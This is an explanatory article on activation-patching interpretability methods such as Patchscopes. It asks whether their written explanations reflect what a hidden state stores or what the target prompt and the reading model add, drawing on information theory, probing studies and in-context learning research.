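# Do explanations made by activation patching show what a hidden state stores or what the target prompt adds?

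## How a hidden state is turned into a written explanation

A large language model computes with vectors, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a person who looks at them. One family of interpretability methods gets a language model to put such a vector into words. A researcher takes a vector from one run of the model, inserts it into a second run on a different text, and lets the model continue writing from there. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known of these methods. SelfIE, a closely related method, appeared the same year.

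The explanation is fluent and often correct, but it is less clear how much of its content comes from the hidden state, because the target prompt and the model that continues it can also supply content. Understanding how these sources can mix requires a rough idea of how a language model computes.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they split text. In *PatchLens*, a paper presenting a browser tool for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". A model assigns a vector to each token and sends the vectors through layers, several dozen in the larger models. Each layer outputs a new vector for each token position, and the vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. A five-token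 prompt in a forty-layer model therefore has two hundred hidden states, and a researcher can save any of them.

Each layer works by adding to the vector it receives. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions, and $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Attention in these models runs only backwards. In the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", the state at "Diana" cannot depend on the words after it, while the state at "Wales" can draw on the whole phrase. That is why researchers who want a model's representation of a person or place usually take it from the last token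 of the name.

To produce text, the model turns the final-layer state at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. It then appends that token to the text and runs again, so a twenty-word description takes at least twenty runs. In each run, the newest position can draw on the whole prompt and the words already written.

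Language models also follow new patterns in the prompt without any change to their weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, after a few lines that each pair a country with its capital, a model will complete the next line with a capital without being told the task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a simple mechanism for this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Take the sequence A B C A B, which C should continue. One attention head, a unit of attention within a layer, copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. A second head, working at the final B, finds the position with that trace and raises the probability of C. These two heads are the whole mechanism in a two-layer model that has only attention, but larger models use something more complicated.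 The worked examples in a prompt are called demonstrations, and many patching methods depend on them.

### From source prompt to description

Patching means replacing a hidden state in one run of a model with a vector from another run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues set out a procedure with four steps, which they call a Patchscope. One of their examples uses Vicuna 13B, an open chatbot model with 13 billion parameters:

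1. Run the inspected model on the source prompt, "Diana, Princess of Wales", and save the hidden state of the last token at some layer.
2. Transform the saved vector if necessary. Within one model it can stay as it is. If a different model is to write the description, the researcher first fits a mapping from the vectors of the inspected model to those of the reading model.
3. Run the reading model on the target prompt up to a chosen layer. Here the target prompt lists three subjects with a short description of each, beginning with "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends in a bare "x", the placeholder.
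4. Replace the hidden state of "x" at that layer with the saved vector, let the computation continue through the remaining layers, and generate text.

In symbols, $(S, i, M, \ell)$ picks out the vector under inspection, and $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$ fixes the set-up that turns it into text. The patch itself is the assignment

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The bar marks the state that the reading model would otherwise have had at that place.

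| Symbol | Meaning | In the Diana example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | source prompt | "Diana, Princess of Wales" |
| $i$ | token position in the source prompt | the last token, "Wales" |
| $M$ | inspected model | Vicuna 13B |
| $\ell$ | layer that supplies the vector | the early layers, one after another |
| $T$ | target prompt | three described subjects, then "x" |
| $i^*$ | token position in the target prompt | the last token, "x" |
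| $f$ | mapping from the vectors of $M$ to those of $M^*$ | the identity (no change) |
| $M^*$ | reading model | Vicuna 13B again |
| $\ell^*$ | layer that receives the vector | the same layer as $\ell$ |

When the state from layer 1 or 2 replaced "x", Vicuna wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", and with the state from layer 3, it wrote "Country in Europe". Both descriptions fit Wales but leave out the rest of the name. With the state from layer 4, it wrote "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort", and with the state from layer 5, it described the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales. It did not name Diana until layer 6, when it also gave the years of her birth and death and mentioned her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work. Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret the sequence as attention gradually adding information from earlier words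 to the last token's state. They decided by hand which part of the name each text referred to.

Because one name is weak evidence, the same procedure was run on the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a dataset of questions about named things. Each generated description was scored by its word overlap with the subject's Wikipedia description. For the Vicuna models, the overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the least popular subjects throughout.

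The fall may have nothing to do with the inspected state. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna produced a correct description ("Socialite and television personality") at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". A patch at layer 7 doesn't change the lower-layer states of "x", the placeholder in the target prompt, and every token generated afterwards can still attend to them. The layer-7 text then describes "x" instead of Paris Hilton, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. That text therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information about Paris Hilton by layer 7.

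The target layer also determines how much computation follows the patch, and therefore how much room the target prompt has to contribute. In the Diana example, the source and target layers are the same, so the vector passes only through layers it has not yet been through. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, an interactive article by Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), uses the same name but patches every state into the first layer, which sends even a late state through almost the whole model a second time. If the patch goes into the last layer, only the conversion into token scores remains, and the wording of the target prompt makes no difference to the predicted token. This is equivalent to the logit lens, an older method that converts an intermediate state directly into token scores.

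### Repetition, relations and descriptions

Target prompts differ in how much they specify in advance. The design that specifies the least is token repetition. In *Patchscopes*, the Google Research blog post that accompanied the paper, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) use the prompt "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". A model that follows the pattern repeats whatever word replaces the question mark. They patch in the layer-4 state of "It" from a text that begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and the model writes "Patchscopes". They interpret this to mean that by layer 4 the pronoun's state already carries information about what the pronoun refers to. The demonstrations are random tokens, so they convey a format and very little subject matter.

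The paper uses repetition prompts mainly to estimate the inspected model's final token prediction from an intermediate state. On four models, the method matched that prediction more often than the logit lens did from layer 10 upwards. It also beat the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained mapping for each layer.

A relation prompt, such as "The largest city in x", has no demonstrations and leaves a gap for the subject. The researcher takes the hidden state of "States" from a text that mentions the United States, patches it into "x", and looks for "New York City" in the output. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested twelve such relations on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They compared the Patchscope with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the answer from the hidden state. The Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of the twelve relations. For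 the chief executives of companies, its accuracy averaged 47.8 per cent across source layers, compared with 5.0 per cent for the probe.

Their scoring was generous to the Patchscope. They kept only cases in which GPT-J answered the ordinary written prompt correctly, and they counted a success if the answer appeared within 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer. The comparison shows that patching in the vector was often enough for the model to produce the right answer. But the prompt already named the relation, so the vector may have only identified the subject.

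The Diana prompt uses few-shot entity description, the most open-ended design. Its demonstrations fix the form of the answer, a subject followed by a colon and a short encyclopedic phrase, and leave the topic to the patched vector. Researchers don't have to list the possible answers in advance, so the method could return a queen consort at layer 4, a category few people would have thought to give a classifier. The drawback is that the reading model also sees a good deal of finished prose in the demonstrations. Some later methods fine-tune the reading model to answer questions about hidden states.

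### Patching as a causal test

Researchers patched hidden states well before anyone used the technique to obtain descriptions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation. In a simple example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes a sentence about the location of the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher replaces one hidden state in that run with the corresponding state from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the model now answers "Paris", that state was enough to produce the new answer in this context.

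Meng and colleagues turned this into a measurement with three runs. In the clean run the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the words "Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the last run they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

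where $o$ is the correct answer, $P_*[o]$ is its probability in the corrupted run, and the other term is its probability once the single state is clean again. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. The result gives independent support to the practice of reading "Wales" and not "Diana".

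*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses causal patching. It saves hidden states while a model reasons step by step, patches them one at a time into a run whose prompt asks for only the answer, and records whether the final answer is correct. The model and the target prompt stay the same, and the model always picks its most probable token, so any change in the answer must come from the patched state.

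These experiments test whether a state affects an output, but they don't describe the state. They measure the indirect effect as a difference between two runs, so whatever the prompt contributes to both runs cancels out. A basic Patchscope returns text from one patched run, with nothing subtracted. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) therefore states that reliable use of Patchscopes and SelfIE requires checking whether their descriptions reflect information in the source state.

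The Diana texts show why the check is needed. "Country in Europe" follows the same pattern as the description of Syria in the target prompt. The layer 6 explanation includes dates, Prince Charles and humanitarian work, none of which appear in the source prompt. Those facts may already have been in the vector at that layer, or Vicuna's later layers may have supplied them once the vector had identified the princess. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information, so the written answer alone doesn't show which parts came from the patched vector.

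## What it means for a hidden state to store information

Whether the layer-6 vector for "Diana, Princess of Wales" already stored the year of her death depends partly on what "stored" means. A simpler case makes the possible meanings easier to compare. Take the hidden state at the last token of "France" and the answer "Paris". Someone who claims that the state stores "Paris" could mean any of four things:

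1. **The state determines the answer.** Two inputs with different answers never produce the same state.
2. **A simple probe can read the answer.** The usual choice is a linear probe, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector.
3. **The reading model can produce the answer from the state**, given a suitable target prompt.
4. **The inspected model uses the answer.** When it processes the source text, its later computation depends on "Paris" being in that state.

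A state can meet the first condition and none of the others. Meeting the second or third doesn't establish the fourth.

### What the state determines

Suppose a researcher fixes the target prompt $T$, the reading model, the layer that receives the patch and the mapping $f$. Suppose also that the model always picks its most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Only the patched vector can then vary, so the output text is a function of that vector, $Y = g_T(h)$. The source text $X$ can affect the output only through $h$, and the data-processing inequality of information theory applies:

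$$I(X;\, g_T(h)) \le I(X;\, h)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. An explanation therefore can't carry more information about the source text than the hidden state does. Sampling tokens at random doesn't raise the limit, because the random choices are independent of the source.

The inequality limits how much the output can vary with the source, but not what else the output can contain. Suppose there are four equally likely source prompts, "France", "Italy", "Japan" and "Thailand". If the target prompt leads the model to name the right capital each time, the output carries two bits of information about the source. If it leads the model to name the right continent, the output carries one bit. If the model writes "Country in Europe" whatever the hidden state is, the output carries zero bits, even though it is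 a true description of France.

Mutual information with the capital is too weak a criterion for saying that a state stores "Paris", because it excludes almost nothing. The token "France" alone determines "Paris", as would an arbitrary code number for the country, and both also determine the length of the French coastline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for BERT, an earlier language model. If every sentence produces unique vectors, those vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself.

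That assumption now has strong support for the kind of model that Patchscopes inspect. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that after random initialisation and ordinary training, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final-layer state at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two prompts with the same state. So if a long article ends with "France", the final-layer state at that word determines every earlier word of the article.

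Getting those words back is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovers a text exactly by trying candidate tokens one position at a time, but it needs the states at all positions. They left an efficient method for the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also says that only one text fits GPT-2's states, but that it is difficult to compute efficiently.

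### What a limited reader can use

A useful notion of storage therefore has to take account of who is reading the state and how much computation they can do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's theory the encrypted messages reveal the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them. For anyone with an ordinary computer they reveal next to nothing. Xu and colleagues replace mutual information with a quantity that depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors. For a state $h$ and an answer $A$ it is

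$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid h), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](A)\right]$$

The term $f[h](A)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct answer after receiving the state. The infimum selects the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$, and $\varnothing$ means the predictor receives no state. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is again mutual information.

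In the example of the four countries, the best prediction without the state gives each capital a probability of one quarter, which leaves two bits of uncertainty. If the best linear probe gives the correct capital a probability of one half each time, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the state holds one usable bit for linear probes. If a language model can name the capital with near certainty from the same vector, the state holds nearly two usable bits for that model.

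V-information measures the information that a chosen family of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, can use. Computation can increase it, as decryption does, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for it. This matters for patching because "Paris" could be computed from "France" in either of two places. The inspected model's layers before the patch may have turned "France" into a vector from which "Paris" is easy to read, or the reading model's layers after the patch may do this. Mutual information is the same in both cases. V-information can differ, provided that the researcher chooses $\mathcal{V}$ in advance and doesn't accidentally include the later layers in it.

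In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) added a way to subtract the information already available from a simpler input. They train one probe on the simpler input and another on that input plus the state, then credit the state with any improvement. If the simpler input were the word "France", the state would earn credit only if adding it made "Paris" easier to predict. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information available from the word itself fades, and that the information from context persists.

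For capitals, a very weak reader may be enough. *Word2vec*-style models give each word a single vector regardless of context, and these vectors already have the regularity that *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) writes as Paris − France + Italy = Rome. The difference between a capital's vector and its country's is roughly the same for many countries, so adding it to the vector for "France" gives a vector near "Paris". For company chief executives, the model can produce answers that simple readers mostly can't recover. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared several linear methods on GPT-J, and none reproduced more than 6 per cent of the model's predictions about chief executives, although GPT-J could name 69 of them correctly when prompted.

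### The older debate about probes

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains trained probes, the answer may come from a probe's training rather than from the hidden state. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows that a model's states encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. They tested this with control tasks, such as a version of part-of-speech tagging in which each word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. They trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

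On states from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the network did almost as well on random tags that had nothing to do with grammar, so its accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about what ELMo's states store.

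The same test works for capitals. Assign every country a random city, so that France gets Lima. A flexible probe trained on enough states from "France" will output "Lima" for a new one. The state determines "Lima" under this assignment just as it determines "Paris" in the real world, and the probe learns the link from the state to "Lima" in training. A basic Patchscope has no trained probe, but the reading model has already learned to link "France" with "Paris" in its own training.

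Pimentel and colleagues rejected the choice that Hewitt and Liang offered. They argued that if probing estimates mutual information, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, and there is no reason to penalise a probe for memorising. This is correct for the first sense of storage, but their own experiment shows why it isn't enough. BERT's states can't, in theory, contain less information about parts of speech than vectors that depend only on the word, yet their estimate for BERT was slightly lower than the one for word vectors in six of eleven languages. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data, and recommended that future work study ease of extraction instead.

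Control tasks are harder to interpret when the probe is a language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted model as its probe, which scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. This score made it the least selective probe in the comparison by the usual rule, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task must come from the probe alone.

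Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probe accuracy, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies it to patched states. Its probes predict whether a state saved during step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into a direct-answer prompt. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control tests for this by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe that detected only position would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

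### Selecting an answer and supplying it

Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest a Patchscope with the target prompt "The capital of X is" to test whether the capital can be extracted from the hidden state for a country. The prompt already gives the reading model the relation, so it is unclear how much the hidden state itself has to contain for the test to succeed.

An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, suggests that a hidden state can represent only a country and still lead the model to its capital. They converted GPT-2 Medium's intermediate states into tokens as it computed the capital of Poland. At layer 18, the state at the last position still gave "Poland". The feed-forward network in layer 19 then added an update that changed it to "Warsaw". When they inserted an update of this kind into runs on nonsense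 text, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times, it promoted "Beijing". Across world capitals, the correct city rose from roughly tenth to third place on average and came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. The update had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, so it doesn't fully explain how the model recalls capitals. Where it works, the same update turns different countries into their capitals, so the vector it is added to needs to represent only the country.

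GPT-J behaves similarly. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), adding a vector for the country-capital task made the model continue "A couple years ago I visited Italy, and I was in" with "Rome". The text supplied Italy, the added vector supplied the relation, and the model's weights supplied the city. In a Patchscope, the target prompt can supply the relation instead.

A state selects an answer if it determines which of several available outputs appears, and it supplies the answer if the content itself comes from the state. Merullo and colleagues used a list of 248 countries and territories. Picking one of them takes about eight bits, since $\log_2 248 \approx 8$. If the model already knows the capitals, a state that identifies the country or territory doesn't need to provide any more bits for the capital's name.

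Some target prompts require even less information from the hidden state. For example, a prompt could contain fifty-word descriptions of France and Japan, followed by an instruction to repeat whichever fits "x". The model needs only one bit from $h$ to choose the right description. The output will be detailed and correct, but all of its wording will come from the prompt. The model would produce the same text if it could read only the continent from $h$. More generally, if a target prompt can lead to only $K$ different outputs, the output carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits about the source, however long the output is.

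With a repetition prompt, the output depends far more on the hidden state. Nothing in "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" favours the word "Patchscopes", so if the model outputs that word, nearly all the information that selected it came from the patched vector. Selecting one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can convey up to about 16 bits.

A hidden state still stores information if all it does is determine which of several possible answers is chosen. A probe tests only for this kind of information, because it picks from a list of labels that its designer wrote. That list is visible in the probe's results, but the reader of a generated explanation sees one fluent sentence and can't easily tell how few alternatives there were.

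### Whether the inspected model uses the answer

A model doesn't need France's capital to process "France won the World Cup in 1998". A Patchscope might still get "Paris" out of the hidden state at "France", because the target prompt requires the capital.

Causal patching within the original task comes closer to measuring what the model uses. Suppose that replacing the state at "France" with one from "Italy" makes the model complete "The capital of France is" with "Rome". The model evidently uses the state, but it may take only the country's identity from it and find the city in later layers. The result therefore doesn't show that the model uses a stored "Paris".

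*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) examined how attention carries a fact from the subject to the end of the prompt. When the subject's state was converted directly into token scores, the correct attribute ranked 999.5 on average, whereas it ranked first in the output of attention, so the attribute was far from prominent in the subject's state. But patching early-layer states back into the subject's positions reduced the rate of successful extraction by up to 50 per cent, so the model depends on something that the intervening layers add. That could include facts about the subject and, for names of several tokens, the subject's identity, since the early states at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" don't yet identify Diana.

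### From a correct explanation to a stored fact

When "The capital of X is" returns "Paris" for a state taken from "France", the inference to storage goes roughly as follows:

1. With the state patched in, the reading model gives the correct answer.
2. The reading model has no access to the source prompt except through the state.
3. The correct answer must therefore have come through the state.
4. Whatever came through the state was stored in it.
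5. The state therefore stores "Paris".

The first premise is an observation. The second, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues rely on, holds by design because once the vector has left its original context, the later computation can't take anything more from the source prompt. The third step fails because "Paris" could still come from the target prompt or the reading model's weights. The second premise implies only that any *difference* between the outputs for two source prompts came through the state. If "France" leads to "Paris" and "Italy" leads to "Rome", the two states must differ in a way that the reading model can use, but a difference in which country they identify would be enough.

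The fourth step is also ambiguous. It is true if "stored" means that the state determines the answer, but that is a weak claim. It doesn't imply that a simple probe could read the answer or that the inspected model uses it.

The third step does hold for some content. If the source prompt contains an invented four-digit code and the target prompt gives no hint of it, a reading model that reproduces the code must have received it through the hidden state, apart from a one-in-ten-thousand chance of guessing it. The step doesn't hold for well-known facts about well-known subjects, because the reading model can probably produce the answer without the hidden state.

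Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim that a Patchscope reveals whether specific information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation". This is the third sense of storage, which includes the computation after the patch in its definition. They don't claim the stronger conclusion. Since later computation can add information, they write that their approach "does not guarantee that the patched representation itself stores all that information". In an appendix, they add that extracting an attribute doesn't mean that the state encodes it explicitly.

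### The attribute-extraction experiment

Their main quantitative evidence for this claim is a comparison with probes on GPT-J, which used relation prompts such as "The largest city in x" for subjects such as the United States. For each fact, they sampled five Wikipedia passages that mention the subject and cut them to windows of at most 20 tokens. After filtering, 12 tasks with 1,453 data points remained. They compared their method with a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier trained separately for each layer. The table gives the average accuracy over source layers, in per cent.

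| Task | Probe | Patchscope | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 37.4 | 38.0 | neither |
| Colour of a fruit's outside | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patchscope |
| Category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 | probe |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patchscope |
| Task done by a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 | Patchscope |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patchscope |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 | Patchscope |
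| Food from a country | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patchscope |
| Position a player plays | 75.9 | 72.2 | neither |
| Sport a player plays | 53.8 | 46.3 | neither |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | neither |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 | neither |

The Patchscope outperformed the probe on six tasks without any training data, and the probe did better on one. The significance tests compare the two methods layer by layer within GPT-J, so they can show that a gap is consistent across layers but not that it would hold for new subjects.

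The probe was also at a disadvantage because it could choose only among objects in its training set, and six of the tasks had fewer than 40 data points. On capitals, the Patchscope averaged 61.6 per cent and the probe scored zero. This result appears only in the appendix because Ghandeharioun and colleagues excluded tasks with too few training examples from the main comparison. Each capital belongs to one country, so a probe tested on an unfamiliar country had probably never seen the right label. Its score of zero is therefore no evidence that capitals are hard to read linearly, and the word-vector arithmetic suggests that they are fairly easy to read that way. The same disadvantage probably affects the probe's score on chief executives, but the separate study of linear methods on GPT-J also found that those methods could read very little on that task.

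Accuracy fell when the state came from a late source layer. The subjects, target prompts and reading model's weights were the same for every source layer, so differences between the states must have caused the fall. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late states shift towards predicting the next token, which makes the attribute less accessible. The output therefore depends on the state, but it is still unclear what the state contributes.

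The selection of examples prevents the experiment from showing whether the patched state stores the answer. The experiment kept only facts that GPT-J could already produce from ordinary text, which prevents gaps in the model's knowledge from counting against the Patchscope. But in every remaining case, GPT-J could get from the subject's name to the answer without help from the patched state. The high scores are therefore equally consistent with a state that contains the answer, New York City, and one that contains only the subject, the United States. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) retested these tasks and found that, for some of them, the descriptions added nothing to what the reading model could get from the input text.

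## What the demonstrations in a target prompt can supply

If a country's vector can lead a model to the capital without containing the capital's name, the rest of the answer has to come from somewhere else, possibly the demonstrations. The target prompt for entity descriptions starts with Syria, then describes Leonardo DiCaprio as "American actor" and Samsung as "South Korean multinational major appliance and consumer electronics corporation". Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the three subjects at random.

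Patching changes only a small part of the computation on this prompt. Suppose a researcher replaces the state that "x" has after layer 6. The reading model then writes its description as follows:

1. It computes the states of all the tokens in the demonstrations. Because "x" comes last, these states are the same whatever vector the researcher patches in.
2. Layers 1 to 6 process "x" as usual, and the patched vector then replaces their result. From layer 7 on, attention at this position adds information from the demonstrations to the vector.
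3. The final state at "x" determines the first output token, usually a colon.
4. The colon goes through every layer as a new token. In layers 1 to 6, its attention can reach the demonstrations and the original states of "x", but not the patched vector. The vector's influence becomes available only from layer 7.
5. Each later token goes through the same process and can also attend to the words already written.

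The vector thus enters at one position, while the demonstrations are available to every new token in every layer. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, a paper on reproducing the influence of demonstrations without including them in the prompt, has a way to measure what they add. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) runs a model on the same query $q$ and answer $y$ with and without demonstrations, and subtracts the attention outputs at each layer:

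$$\delta O^{(\ell)}(q,y) = O_{\text{ctx}}^{(\ell)}(q,y) - O_{\text{non-ctx}}^{(\ell)}(q,y)$$

### From attention to copied words

Some attention heads can turn a demonstration into output by continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing A B C A B with C. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls these induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head in Llama-3-8B gives to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. About 3 per cent of the heads, or roughly 30 of 1,024, scored at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98.

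In the entity prompt, the words after the three colons are "Country", "American" and "South". After the model generates a colon, an induction head would therefore raise the scores of those words. If the model then generates "American", the head would raise the score of "actor", which follows the only earlier "American". The patched vector may have influenced the choice of "American", but "actor" requires no further contribution from it.

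Olsson and colleagues also propose a looser version, in which heads match tokens that are similar but not identical. A vector for another film star could then match "Leonardo DiCaprio". Their evidence that such heads account for most in-context learning is causal in small attention-only models but mainly correlational in large ones.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced a matching step of this kind in three models with three to four billion parameters. Their prompts label sentences of one class "foo" and those of another "bar". Around twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the hidden state of the label that follows it. When the model reaches a new sentence, around ninety heads in the upper layers compare its class with the stored ones and copy the matching label. Replacing one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class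 changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18 on average, while replacing it with another from the same class barely changed them.

However, this circuit may have little effect in the entity prompt. Gao and Gao found that the copying heads need a signal that some label has already appeared twice. Without it, they attend to the start of the prompt and do not favour any label. The three descriptions in the entity prompt are all different, so this signal may be missing. But the study covered only two-class labelling, so it is unclear how far the result applies to descriptions of several words.

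### Four possible contributions

Demonstrations can contribute four kinds of prompt-induced content:

| Contribution | What it is | Example from the entity prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Format | the form of the answer, whatever its topic | a colon, then a short phrase without a verb |
| Candidate labels | the answers or categories the model chooses from | country, actor, corporation |
| Subject matter | the topic the model assumes for the new item | well-known people, places and companies |
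| Strings to copy | sequences of words the model can reproduce exactly | "American actor" |

Nearly all the descriptions that Ghandeharioun and colleagues print follow the demonstrations' format. The demonstrations' effect on subject matter is harder to isolate. When they patched in the layer-1 state of "Live" from "Saturday Night Live", Pythia 12B, another open model, completed the name as "Live Nation" and described an American concert promoter. With the layer-1 state of "Four" from "Nineteen Eighty-Four", it produced "Four Seasons", the hotel chain. The demonstrations can explain at most part of these results. Neither word is a company name by itself, and a prompt that describes Samsung makes companies more likely, but "Nation" and "Seasons" must come from the model's own associations.

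At layer 2, Pythia described "Will Smith" as "American actor", the same description the prompt gives for DiCaprio. Because the description is also correct, the text alone doesn't show whether the model copied it. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) avoids this problem by counting a copied answer as an error only when it is wrong. For example, if a prompt pairs "Dolphin" with 2 and "Beautiful" with 5, each number is the word's vowel count, so the answer for "Octopus" is 3. A model that answers 2 or 5 has made a copying error. By the same rule, "American actor" would be a copying error for Queen Victoria but not for Will Smith.

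Ali and colleagues used the vowel task to find neurons that contribute to these errors. Removing those neurons improved results on a wide range of other tasks, which suggests that different tasks share some of the mechanisms for copying. Copying may therefore not be limited to number puzzles.

### Which features of demonstrations matter

Research on ordinary prompts has tested several of these contributions separately. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 labelled examples of a task and then replaced the labels with random ones from the same set. Across 12 models, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes usually did more damage:

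- Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus cost 3 to 16 points in several of the set-ups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label.
- Removing the pairing of inputs and labels left performance close to, or below, what the model achieved with no demonstrations.

On this evidence, a model gets more from the format, the candidate labels and the subject matter than from whether each pair is correct. An entity prompt that called Syria an actor and DiCaprio a country might work almost as well as the original. But Min and colleagues tested only classification and multiple choice. They suspected that correct outputs might be unnecessary for text generation too, but left that to future work.

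*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) comes closer to testing it, although with speech instead of text. The paper shuffled the labels among the demonstrations given to two audio-language models. Both models still answered in the right format, but their transcriptions became worse. The paper attributes this to transcription being open-ended, so that mismatched examples can convey only the format. In tasks with two or four possible labels, the shuffled examples still showed the models every label they could choose from.

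Entity description resembles transcription in this respect. Several of Vicuna's descriptions of Queen Victoria include the dates of her reign. Three demonstrations can't contain those dates, so the dates must come from the vector or from the reading model's knowledge. But the demonstrations can supply a short generic phrase such as "American actor".

Labels can also have much more influence than the random-label experiment suggests. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models of up to eight billion parameters with eight demonstrations, each pairing a description of an animal with "cat" or "dog". With balanced labels, the models identified dogs in 51 to 86 per cent of cases. When all eight labels were "cat", they did so in at most 12 per cent. When the labels were five nonsense tokens, such as "vex" and "orb", four models gave those tokens 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and "dog"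 less than 0.2 per cent.

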